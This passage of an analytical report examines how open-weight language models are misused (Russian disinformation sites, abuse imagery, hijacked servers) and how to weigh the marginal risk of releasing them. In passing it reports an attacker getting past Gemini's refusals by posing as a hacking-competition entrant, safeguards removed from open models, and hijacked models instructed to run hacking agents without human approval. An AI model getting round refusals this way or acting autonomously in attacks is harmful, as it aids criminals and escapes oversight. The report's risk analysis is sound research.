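CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news websites and the clearest case of a state-backed operation running an open-weight language model on its own machines. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 websites the network had set up that year, most of them posing as local media in the United States, France, Germany and elsewhere. The analysts think John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and Russian military intelligence. The US Treasury and the *Washington Post* have reported that military intelligence helped pay for his language model servers.

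Recorded Future never observed those servers in operation, so it relied on indirect evidence. At a public discussion in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama. In a French television interview, he showed a script that called Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models. A website linked to him displayed the login page of another program for chatting with such models. Some CopyCop articles also contained stray chatbot replies, including one with a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2023.

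The analysts use these clues to suggest two modified versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The evidence that the network hosts some version of Llama seems good, but the choice of these two is closer to an educated guess. The analysts chose them partly because they are the most popular uncensored versions, and the dates don't match exactly. The analysts also call the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others.

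CopyCop used the model mainly to rewrite articles from real news organisations, which made the fake sites look busy. People prepared the damaging stories, such as invented corruption scandals and deepfake videos of supposed victims. Of 35 new sites for American readers, only six had carried CopyCop's own inventions or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news. Recorded Future counts the self-hosted model among several "marginal improvements" and thinks it hampered the network, because removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. One published article contained the model's request for clarification instead of the rewritten text.

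The network has remained active. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 of its campaigns against Armenia since spring 2025. They spread fabricated stories, on subjects from assassinations to marriage scandals, that reached millions of social media users. The investigators traced the campaigns through website forensics and social media analysis, which work whichever model wrote the text. Reach doesn't measure how many readers changed their minds, which researchers usually study in persuasion experiments.

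### Sexual abuse material

The best evidence about sexual abuse material concerns image models. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes such material, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. It assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under UK law. Offenders on the forum favoured Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, because they could run it privately and fine-tune it.

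In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. The investigation began after Instagram reported his account for distributing such images. Nothing on his own computer had flagged the images as he made them, so police might never have learned of them if he had kept them to himself.

There is less evidence about language models. In 2025 the security company UpGuard found chatbot servers whose owners had accidentally exposed users' messages on the internet. In the messages it collected, UpGuard counted 108 role-play scenarios, five of which involved children. The servers used llama.cpp, a program for running downloaded models, so the weights must have been public or leaked. UpGuard could not tell who the users were. Five scenarios from badly configured servers show that this use exists, but they are almost no help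 in estimating how common it is.

### Extremist use

Malicious use of open-weight models is least documented among extremists. The closest thing to a documented case with a named model was a stunt by Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber. In 2022 he fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism, then used it to run bots that posted about 15,000 messages there in a day. The model is known because Kilcher announced what he had done. Hugging Face blocked downloads of the fine-tuned model soon afterwards.

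Counterterrorism researchers have so far mostly counted the models available. NCITE, a consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, studies models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of these "abliterated" models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Extremists could use them, but so could novelists and security researchers, and the count doesn't show who does. The evidence behind the gravest fear, that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, also comes from tests so far.

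### What hosts can see and nobody else can

OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and had a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI could investigate because the operators' requests passed through its computers, which would not have happened if they had used a downloaded model.

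A model's host can also connect activities that look unrelated from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with its own social media channels. The same accounts produced batches of comments for X and Telegram profiles that showed no open connection to Rybar. OpenAI could match the posts to the accounts that had generated them, while an outsider would have had to infer the link from writing style or timing.

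Google has had similar advantages with its closed Gemini models. Its analysts found PromptFlux, an experimental malware program, while searching VirusTotal uploads for code that contacted Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). Google then disabled the associated accounts and infrastructure. An Iranian state-backed group revealed more when it asked Gemini for help with a script that contained its control server's address and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used these to disrupt the group's wider campaign. Google would not have received this information from the request if the group had run a model on its own computer.

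Z.ai, which develops open-weight models, wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts that developers lose this visibility when they release weights. It adds that a hosted service can label its output as AI-generated, but people who run a model themselves can remove any label.

Vicens reported in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that SentinelOne and Censys surveyed exposed Ollama servers and found hundreds on which someone had removed the guardrails. This is consistent with misuse but doesn't establish it, because people also remove them for harmless reasons.

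In 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes how attackers sent it the full instructions for an automated hacking agent. The instructions called for a model to plan break-ins, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. By hijacking other people's models, attackers avoid both the computing bill and the account bans that a commercial provider would impose. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them scans and attempts to use stolen access keys. The operation was real, but the decoy had no model behind it, so Symantec learned what the attackers wanted but not how well a model would have performed. The attackers also targeted companies' paid accounts with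 commercial models, so open-weight models were only part of their supply.

Nearly every case in which someone identified an open-weight model depended on a slip or a disclosure. LameHug contained the name of its model, the Hong Kong group left its logs on a server, and Dougan showed his script on television. More careful users are presumably missing from the record. Publicity also inflates the record, because security companies gain attention by announcing the first AI-powered attack of a given kind, and PromptLock shows how easily such an announcement can be mistaken. Multiplying the known cases by some factor therefore wouldn't correct the count.

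### Skilled attackers and opportunists

The harm that open weights add depends on what an attacker could have done without them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. The taxonomy helps to separate two groups that people often lump together as "malicious actors".

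A skilled group such as APT28 scores highly on all six. It broke into computers long before language models existed and would continue without open-weight models. Open weights can save it time, keep its requests private and remove the risk of a ban, but it can also get much of this in other ways, such as by using stolen access tokens or disguising its requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked attacker who was refused help by Gemini, then got useful answers by pretending to take part in a hacking competition.

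Opportunists with little skill or money, who may give up if the first chatbot refuses, gain more from a model that never refuses and costs nothing to run. Modifying a model so that it never refuses used to require a specialist, but a person with a $400 laptop can now do it, according to an expert quoted by Michigan Public. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested, though this was again a laboratory result.

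Tse and colleagues argue that at the frontier the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because the largest models need so much computing power and expertise. That is true of people who run Kimi K3 on their own hardware, but less true of people who rent access from a hosting company or hijack someone else's server. For now, though, an opportunist who wants full privacy is mostly limited to models that fit on a cheap computer. CopyCop's experience suggests that a model of that size can rewrite large amounts of text, but with embarrassing mistakes. That is enough for spam and perhaps for simple scams, but far from enough for breaking into a well-defended network.

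Even ordinary criminals often do not need AI. Incident responders told Axios in late 2025 that most attackers still relied overwhelmingly on familiar methods such as phishing emails and stolen passwords. Criminals may well use language models to write some of those emails, but an attacker who already has a working password has little need for a model.

### How much of the misuse is due to open weights

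Nobody can calculate the share of AI misuse that is due to open weights. That would require the number of incidents involving downloaded models, the number involving closed models, and an estimate of how many would have happened without open weights. Only developers of closed models can count any of these incidents directly, and they miss abuse that their monitoring doesn't detect.

The individual cases support more limited judgements. LameHug would probably have worked with a closed model or with ordinary commands, so public weights seem to have mattered little. The group behind the Hong Kong servers had Claude Code as well as DeepSeek, and losing DeepSeek would have made its work somewhat less convenient. Open weights protected CopyCop from bans, but the Russian campaigns that OpenAI exposed had used a closed service despite that risk. The evidence that open weights made a difference is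 strongest for sexual abuse imagery. Mainstream commercial services try to block it and report it to the authorities, and offenders chose a downloadable model because it let them avoid such controls. However, that case involves an image model, so it can't settle how much harm language models do.

Few cases of misuse have been confirmed, which leaves open whether misuse is rare or often goes undetected. But some harms, such as a wave of crippling attacks on hospitals or banks, would be obvious from the damage even if investigators never found out what software the attackers had used. The open-weight cases identified so far look more like familiar espionage, propaganda and abuse with part of the work automated.

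The known malicious uses mostly involve models much weaker than the best ones now available for download. The best ones have been public only since the summer of 2026, and investigators can take months to find an intrusion and publish their findings.

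## What one more release adds to the risk

When Moonshot published Kimi K3, people could already download GLM-5.2 and many weaker models. Whether the release made the world more dangerous depends on its marginal risk, which is the difference in expected harm between the world with Kimi K3's weights public and the same world without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models in general as the extent to which they increase harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible.

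The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds, while the total risk also includes the harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose fraud costs a country $1 billion a year and would cost $1.01 billion after a release. The marginal risk is $10 million a year and the total is $1.01 billion. A government setting its budget for fighting fraud needs to know the total, while a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know at least the marginal risk.

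A model's capability is what it can do, usually as measured by a test. It leads to harm only when someone uses the model to do something they could not otherwise have done and gets past the defences. A very capable model may add little risk if equally good ones are available, and a modest one may add a lot. In 2024, for example, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which anyone could make with image models small enough to run on a phone.

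### Phishing, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps, based on how computer security specialists model threats. They apply the steps to seven earlier studies, including one by Hazell (2023) on spear phishing, in which an attacker sends emails tailored to each victim.

1. **Name the threat.** The analyst specifies who would do what, and with which resources. Hazell did this clearly: low-skilled attackers plan the campaign and leave the writing to a language model.
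2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Criminals wrote convincing phishing emails long before language models existed. Hazell described some successful scams but did not estimate how much damage they do overall, so a reader can't tell whether more emails would make a large difference.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Email services filter messages, and operating systems warn about suspicious files. Hazell said little about how well such protections work.
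4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** A better email does more harm only if it gets through and fools more people than the one the attacker would otherwise have sent. Filters can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. Hazell did not examine whether open models help attackers get around them.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could adapt.** They might use language models to detect phishing, for instance. Hazell discussed this, but not whether existing defences were already good enough.
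6. **State the assumptions.** One is that writing emails is what holds attackers back. If it was already cheap, a model that writes them for free changes little. Hazell did not spell this out.

Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven studies. They conclude that none of the six shows on its own that open models add risk, but not that the studies were wrong. A lack of evidence for marginal risk also doesn't show that the risk is low.

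The added risk depends largely on the baseline, meaning what the analyst assumes people would use without the release. A phisher who can't download a model might write the emails himself or get around a closed chatbot's safeguards. The open model adds little risk if the chatbot keeps writing the emails, but more if the provider notices and closes his account after a week. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed services are safe, because their safeguards fail too.

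The conclusions can also become outdated. The low risk rating for software flaws depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. At the time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had automated the search for flaws with an open model. Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated attack on a company network, so somebody should redo the analysis.

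### What OpenAI compared before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who has millions of dollars for computing but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They made gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. Then they compared it with three models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the normal version.

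In biology, the worst-case gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but often only by a little. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and was slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It clearly beat all three of the other open-weight models only on a new test of troubleshooting experiments. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and beat DeepSeek by roughly 3 to 5 points. It never beat o3 at hacking, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

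Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier, a finding that contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. Their comparison of capabilities is careful, but it covers only part of the path from capability to harm. The researchers acknowledge that they considered only test scores, although a model that is easier to run might do more damage than its scores suggest. They also did not try to make the rival models more dangerous, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do at worst and makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. However, the researchers may also have underestimated gpt-oss, which would have the opposite effect.

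When the gap between models is small, one more release could add very little risk even if the total risk is already worrying. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that on one of the biology tests, the best open-weight and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

The comparison was already partly out of date when OpenAI published it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the SecureBio tests, so DeepSeek was the only open-weight rival in them. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But by the time of publication, it was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. In hacking, all the models that OpenAI tried in 2025 failed on its simulated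 networks, and less than a year later an open-weight model completed an attack on one of AISI's. The networks differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a finding of "little better than what is out there" clearly goes out of date quickly.

An open-weight release is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest a model whenever its training, available tools or form of release changes materially, but retesting an open-weight model can only inform the next release.

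### "Others will release it anyway"

Suppose the tests find that a new model is clearly more dangerous than anything people can download. Its developer may still want to publish it, and might argue as follows:

1. Another developer will soon publish a model that is about as capable.
2. People who would misuse our model would misuse that one instead, with about the same results.
3. Our release therefore adds little harm.
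4. Our release has benefits that would otherwise be lost, so we should publish.

The first premise, that a rival will soon release a similar model, is a forecast. It is often reasonable, since open-weight models have lately followed closed ones within months. Even so, if the rival model would have come six months later, releasing now adds six months of misuse and takes away six months in which defenders could have prepared. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Five developers who each expect the others to publish may all publish, even if each would have held back had it expected the others to do the same. Published weights also give rivals something to build on, so their next model arrives sooner.

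The second premise concerns substitutes, and whether a substitute is adequate depends on the attacker. An attacker who has only a laptop cannot replace a model that runs on it with one that needs a rack of accelerators.

Some companies have put a version of this argument into their safety policies. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, these policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general. A model that a competitor has already released is also a stronger basis for comparison than one it might release.

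The forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a badly run biology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of other such laboratories is no defence. That is right, but a correct calculation of marginal risk gives the same answer. A second such laboratory raises the monthly chance of at least one pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, so it adds almost a full 1%. A second model release adds little risk only if it gives people nothing they couldn't get from the first.

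In the comments on *marginal risk is bs*, one participant reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another objected with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and without one of the developers it is still 96%. Each can truthfully claim a marginal risk of only 3.2 percentage points, yet together they are responsible for all 99.2. Marginal risks do not have to add up to the total, so a group can do great harm even if no single member's decision makes much difference.

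### Small increases and moving baselines

Marginal risk can also understate how much risk accumulates over a series of releases. Suppose each release raises the total risk by 3% from its level after the previous release. After twenty releases, the risk is about 81% higher than at the start (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81), even though each developer could honestly report an increase of 3%.

The 3% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. It might be zero for a release that only copies what others offer, and the total can fall if defences improve faster than models do. But the concern doesn't depend on the exact number. Bengio and colleagues warn that the total can grow substantially even if the marginal risk of each release looks acceptable. Wallace and colleagues caution that, under their own method, a series of releases could push open-weight models to dangerous levels without any clear jump.

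The increases go unnoticed because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI systems (for example, one with only the technology of 2023), with a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. In the example above, the twentieth developer would report an increase of 81% if it measured from the start and 3% if it measured from the nineteenth release. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, so when one offers reassurance about added risk, a reader may not know which baseline it is based on.

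A post-AI baseline is the right one for measuring what a single release changes, since it would be odd to blame the twentieth developer for harm that the first nineteen had already made possible. But somebody also has to track the cumulative risk, and no single developer has much reason to. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. They also propose lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. Those checks could also let cumulative risk grow unnoticed, because a model well below the frontier in 2028 may be more dangerous than any model of 2026. To limit this problem, their framework sets fixed "red lines" for outcomes such as biological attacks. A developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses one, no matter what competitors have done.

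### The most willing developer decides

Suppose ten developers could each publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. A single release makes the ability public, even if the other nine developers hold back. If the ten decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

This arithmetic seems to only partly support the argument that others will release the model anyway. For any one of the ten developers, the chance that at least one of the other nine publishes is 61%. A developer that rules out its own release lowers the overall chance only slightly, from 65% to 61%, but one that publishes raises it from 61% to 100%. Its decision therefore still makes a difference, even though another developer will probably publish.

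*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why the one who goes ahead is likely to be mistaken. In its model, *N* people can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful, and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person then gets it wrong about 16% of the time, but the chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. This happens even if nobody is selfish or biased towards action. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be too high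 for the same reason that the winner of an auction often pays too much.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position set a higher threshold for acting. Before acting, each should ask what the action would probably be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one of their examples, someone who decides alone should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two people and to 1 for each of four. This assumes that everyone is acting for the common good, but AI developers also want customers and prestige, so real releases probably need an even higher threshold.

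This argument can be taken too far. If publishing a model would do more good than harm, it helps that only one of ten developers has to recognise this for the model to be released. If all ten had to agree, the most pessimistic would decide, and useful models would stay private. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity.

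The 65% figure also assumes that the ten developers decide independently, which is doubtful because they read the same research, hire each other's staff and often run similar tests. If each has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance of at least one release could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. It would be 10% if a shared belief led all ten to publish or hold back together, and 100% if they took turns so that exactly one always published.

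Rivalry and regulation also change each developer's chance of publishing. A developer that expects to be overtaken may become more willing to publish, while a government could make every developer in its country more cautious at once. Developers also differ in how willing they are to publish. If one has a 60% chance of publishing and nine others have a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one publishes is 63%. Persuading the other nine not to publish would lower it only to 60%.

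### What holding back costs

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework for marginal risk does not weigh risks against benefits or count what people lose when a developer keeps a model private. A full assessment of a release would compare its marginal benefit with its marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may well outweigh the risks for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. The decision is harder for models near the frontier, where both the benefits and the risks are larger.

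Withholding a model would also hurt defenders and researchers. Tse and colleagues note that a security team can adapt an open-weight model and run it on its own systems to look for flaws or respond to a break-in, without depending on a few closed providers. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Earlier open models had helped researchers discover attacks that also worked on closed ones. This helped the closed models' developers, though criminals can find attacks the same way.

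But if others will soon release a similar model anyway, withholding this one does less harm, just as releasing it adds less risk. The security team can use the other model when it appears, and will lose only the time in between. A developer can't fairly assume that attackers have a good substitute while defenders have none. It would need to show that its model offers legitimate users something the rival's doesn't, such as better support for their language or a size that fits their hardware, and that attackers would gain less from the same feature.

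Another advantage of waiting is that a developer unsure about the risk can still publish once it has better evidence. In the meantime, though, defenders without access to a good closed model must manage with older tools, and attackers may not wait. How much harm the delay does depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more when both have the same model.

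## Why attackers and defenders might settle into an equilibrium

Suppose a bank's security team and a gang that wants to rob the bank both start using Kimi K3. The gang writes better phishing emails, the bank builds a better filter, and a year later the bank is losing about as much money as before. Some people expect attackers and defenders to reach an equilibrium like this, a state in which neither side gains by changing what it does. An equilibrium could favor either side and involve a little harm or a lot.

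### What an equilibrium is not

A shop that loses $300 a week to thieves is in equilibrium with them if a second guard would cost more than he saved and no more thieves think the shop worth a visit. This holds even if stealing from the shop is easy. The offense-defense balance compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent or limit the attack, and in an equilibrium it can favour either side. An equilibrium also differs from a stalemate, in which neither side makes progress, because these thieves still steal something every week.

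An equilibrium can still be expensive or destructive. Clayton (2020), a computer scientist at Cambridge, summarised estimates that he and his colleagues had made of the costs of online crime. Pure cybercrime came to about 10 cents per person and fraud that had moved online, such as bank fraud, to tens of dollars, but spending on defence came to about $100. Crime may stay level only because people keep spending on defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2021) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, an intermediate offensive advantage is the worst case, because deterrence then takes large armies and the wars that still break out are longer and more destructive. Hackers aren't states, but the result is a reason not to assume that an even contest does little harm.

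In a Red Queen race, both sides keep improving and neither becomes better off. Spammers and the makers of spam filters have been in one for decades. The share of spam that gets through can stay level all that time, which looks like an equilibrium, but the gap between the two sides is stable only while both keep improving. A filter maker who stopped would soon let in more spam.

### When attackers crowd each other out

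Attackers can reach an equilibrium even if defenders never react, because attackers interfere with one another. An attack is worth attempting as long as its expected payoff exceeds its cost, which *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) writes as *b*(1 − *p*) > *c*, where *b* is what a successful attack earns, *p* is the chance that the defender blocks it, and *c* is the cost of an attempt.

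If a successful attack earns $1,000 and each attempt costs $100, attacking is profitable while more than 10% of attempts succeed. New attackers keep joining, the easy victims run out, and the success rate falls to 10%, where attackers only break even and nobody else has a reason to join. If a free model then cuts the cost of an attempt to $10, attackers join until the success rate falls to 1%. To make attacks unprofitable, defenders then have to block more than 99% of them, rather than more than 90%.

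The number of successful attacks at the new equilibrium depends on how quickly the success rate falls as attempts increase. The table starts from 1,000 attempts.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Attackers' total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, at $100 per attempt | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | $100,000 |
| At $10, if success falls with the square root of attempts | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |
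| At $10, if success falls in proportion to attempts | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $100,000 |
| At $10, if success falls with the square of attempts | about 3,200 | 1% | about 32 | about $32,000 |

If the success rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, ten times as many attempts still produce 100 successes. If it falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, attempts have to rise a hundredfold before the rate reaches 1%, and successful attacks rise tenfold. Every row is an equilibrium because the attackers' total winnings equal their total costs. Showing that the contest will settle therefore doesn't show that the number of successful attacks will be tolerable.

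Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, argue that phishing resembles the last row. They borrow a model from the economics of fishing and treat the money that people can be tricked out of as a stock that grows back at a limited rate. Each theft shrinks the stock, perhaps by more than the sum stolen, because the victim becomes more careful with the rest. The amount that phishers can sustainably steal therefore rises with their total effort up to a peak and then falls. A single gang that controlled all phishing would stop at or before the peak. Independent phishers go past it, because each keeps what he steals while all of them share the damage to the stock. They keep joining until the average phisher earns no more than he could in another job. Cheaper tools then attract more effort, which depletes the stock further and lowers the total takings.

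They estimated that American phishing victims lost about $61 million a year, assuming that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a phishing site each year and that half of those users lost $200 each. They acknowledged that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but it was about a fiftieth of one prominent survey estimate. It amounts to about $540 a year for each of the 113,000 participants that other researchers had counted in an underground market.

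The forecast that cheaper phishing lowers total losses holds only if phishers are already past the peak. If they are short of it, cheaper phishing raises total losses. Herley and Florêncio's evidence that phishers are past the peak is that about two thirds of people had received phishing emails. This seems thin, because someone who has deleted a clumsy email claiming to be from a prince may still fall for a good one claiming to be from a colleague. A language model might also enlarge the stock by fooling people whom earlier emails would not have fooled. And the argument covers only attackers who care about breaking even, not those who want destruction for its own sake.

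### What holds attackers back

Attackers also face limits besides each other. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, which quotes a panel of security practitioners, describes several and explains why automating part of an attack may not lead to many more successful attacks.

Extra effort usually brings diminishing returns. An attacker who uses AI to write tailored emails faster can spend the time saved finding more employees to target. The first are easy to target because their jobs and interests are on public profiles. Later ones are harder to identify, and the attacker knows less about them that would make a message plausible.

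Automating one step of an attack also shifts the bottleneck to another. Even a simple phishing attack involves finding targets, writing to them, stealing their passwords, using the passwords and laundering the money. If the first two steps take half of a gang's time, automating them completely can at most double the number of attacks, and it will do less if money launderers are scarce. A language model helps greatly with text and code, but not with finding people willing to lend their bank accounts. Well-funded state hackers may not be constrained by the technical steps at all. One of the panellists said that they are generally limited by intelligence about their targets. AI should therefore make the most difference once it can handle every slow step of an attack.

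Attackers can also lose a technique by using it. If one employee reports a scam email, the administrator can block it for the whole company. Another panellist said that when an easy new way into a common product appears, ransomware groups all scan the internet for vulnerable organisations and run out of victims within a couple of weeks. Attackers are especially careful with zero-days, flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about, because a detected attack may lead the maker to fix the flaw. They would be less careful if a model could find a replacement for a few dollars. An attacker can also reuse a detected technique against other organisations, unless the first victim warns them.

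Fear of retaliation restrains some attackers. A ransomware gang once apologised after one of its affiliates attacked a children's hospital, and governments hesitate to attack each other's systems when their own are just as vulnerable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) expects AI to weaken this restraint by disguising clues to an attacker's identity, such as the timing of an attack or the way files are named. Golden Gate Institute also points out that AI may bring in poorer attackers with less to lose.

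More attacks tend to provoke stronger defences. A company that has been robbed trains its staff and buys better tools, and a year of severe attacks may persuade software makers to take security more seriously. These responses come only after some damage, and the organisations harmed are often not the ones that caused the weakness.

Finally, defenders can use many of the attackers' tools. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fuzzers, programs that bombard other software with random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as some people had feared, but defenders now rely on them to secure widely used software. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expect language models to follow the same path and to favour defenders once there is a new equilibrium. They also warn that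 the transition may be tumultuous, and that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

### Fast change favours attackers

Defenders have some advantages. A software maker can look for bugs before release, when attackers don't yet have the program. Golden Gate Institute estimates that defenders spend much more than attackers in total, and security companies can pool what they learn from many customers. But attackers can choose the weakest targets, and the fastest attackers can go after the slowest defenders.

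Defenders are slow with good reason, since security measures can themselves do damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Golden Gate Institute imagines a large retailer that tests an AI security system for ten months with very good results, then switches it on in November. The system mistakes the Cyber Monday rush for an attack and blocks millions of customers. An attacker whose new tool fails can try another.

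Delays from testing and approval matter more as AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. Suppose attackers need 30 days of technical work to exploit a newly announced flaw, and defenders need 20 days to fix it, with 5 for technical work and 15 for testing and approval. The defenders finish 10 days before the attackers. If AI makes technical work ten times faster for both sides but testing and approval take as long as before, the attackers need 3 days and the defenders need 15.5, so the system is exposed for 12.5 days.

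Golden Gate Institute concludes that rapid change generally helps attackers until conditions stabilize, which it says may not happen. If this is right, two people who agree on every mechanism above can still disagree about open weights, because one expects a pause in which defenders catch up and the other expects a new model every few months.

### The argument from history

New technology has alarmed defenders many times before. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues from that record roughly as follows:

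1. Technologies that could help attackers have changed enormously. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, and the cost of reading a human genome by a factor of about a million.
2. If changes of this size usually upset the balance, the record would show it.
3. It shows no lasting upset. No country has gained a decisive advantage in hacking, biological attacks have not noticeably increased, and the share of people killed in war each year had almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013.
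4. Anyone who expects AI to be different therefore has to explain why.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation for the stability is that most attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it has conquered, and a hacker has to protect his own computers. A technology that makes attack easier exposes its owner too. As a commenter pointed out, this explanation doesn't apply to a lone person who wants to destroy everything.

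For hacking, the third premise has better support than Tabarrok gives it. In 2019 a team of security researchers repeated their 2012 study of cybercrime. In the meantime, phones had replaced PCs, Android had overtaken Windows, and many services had moved to the cloud. Yet Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* reports that the overall pattern was much the same. Payment fraud had doubled but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Exceptions included the rise of ransomware and the damage done by NotPetya, a cyberweapon that spread far beyond its target.

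More recent figures look less stable. People reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2025, up 26% from $16.6 billion the year before, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The number of complaints rose by 17%. Reported losses from AI-driven scams were $893 million, only about 4% of the total, though victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. One year's increase in losses could be a step towards a new equilibrium, the start of a longer rise, or partly the result of more people reporting.

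### Do the records measure the balance?

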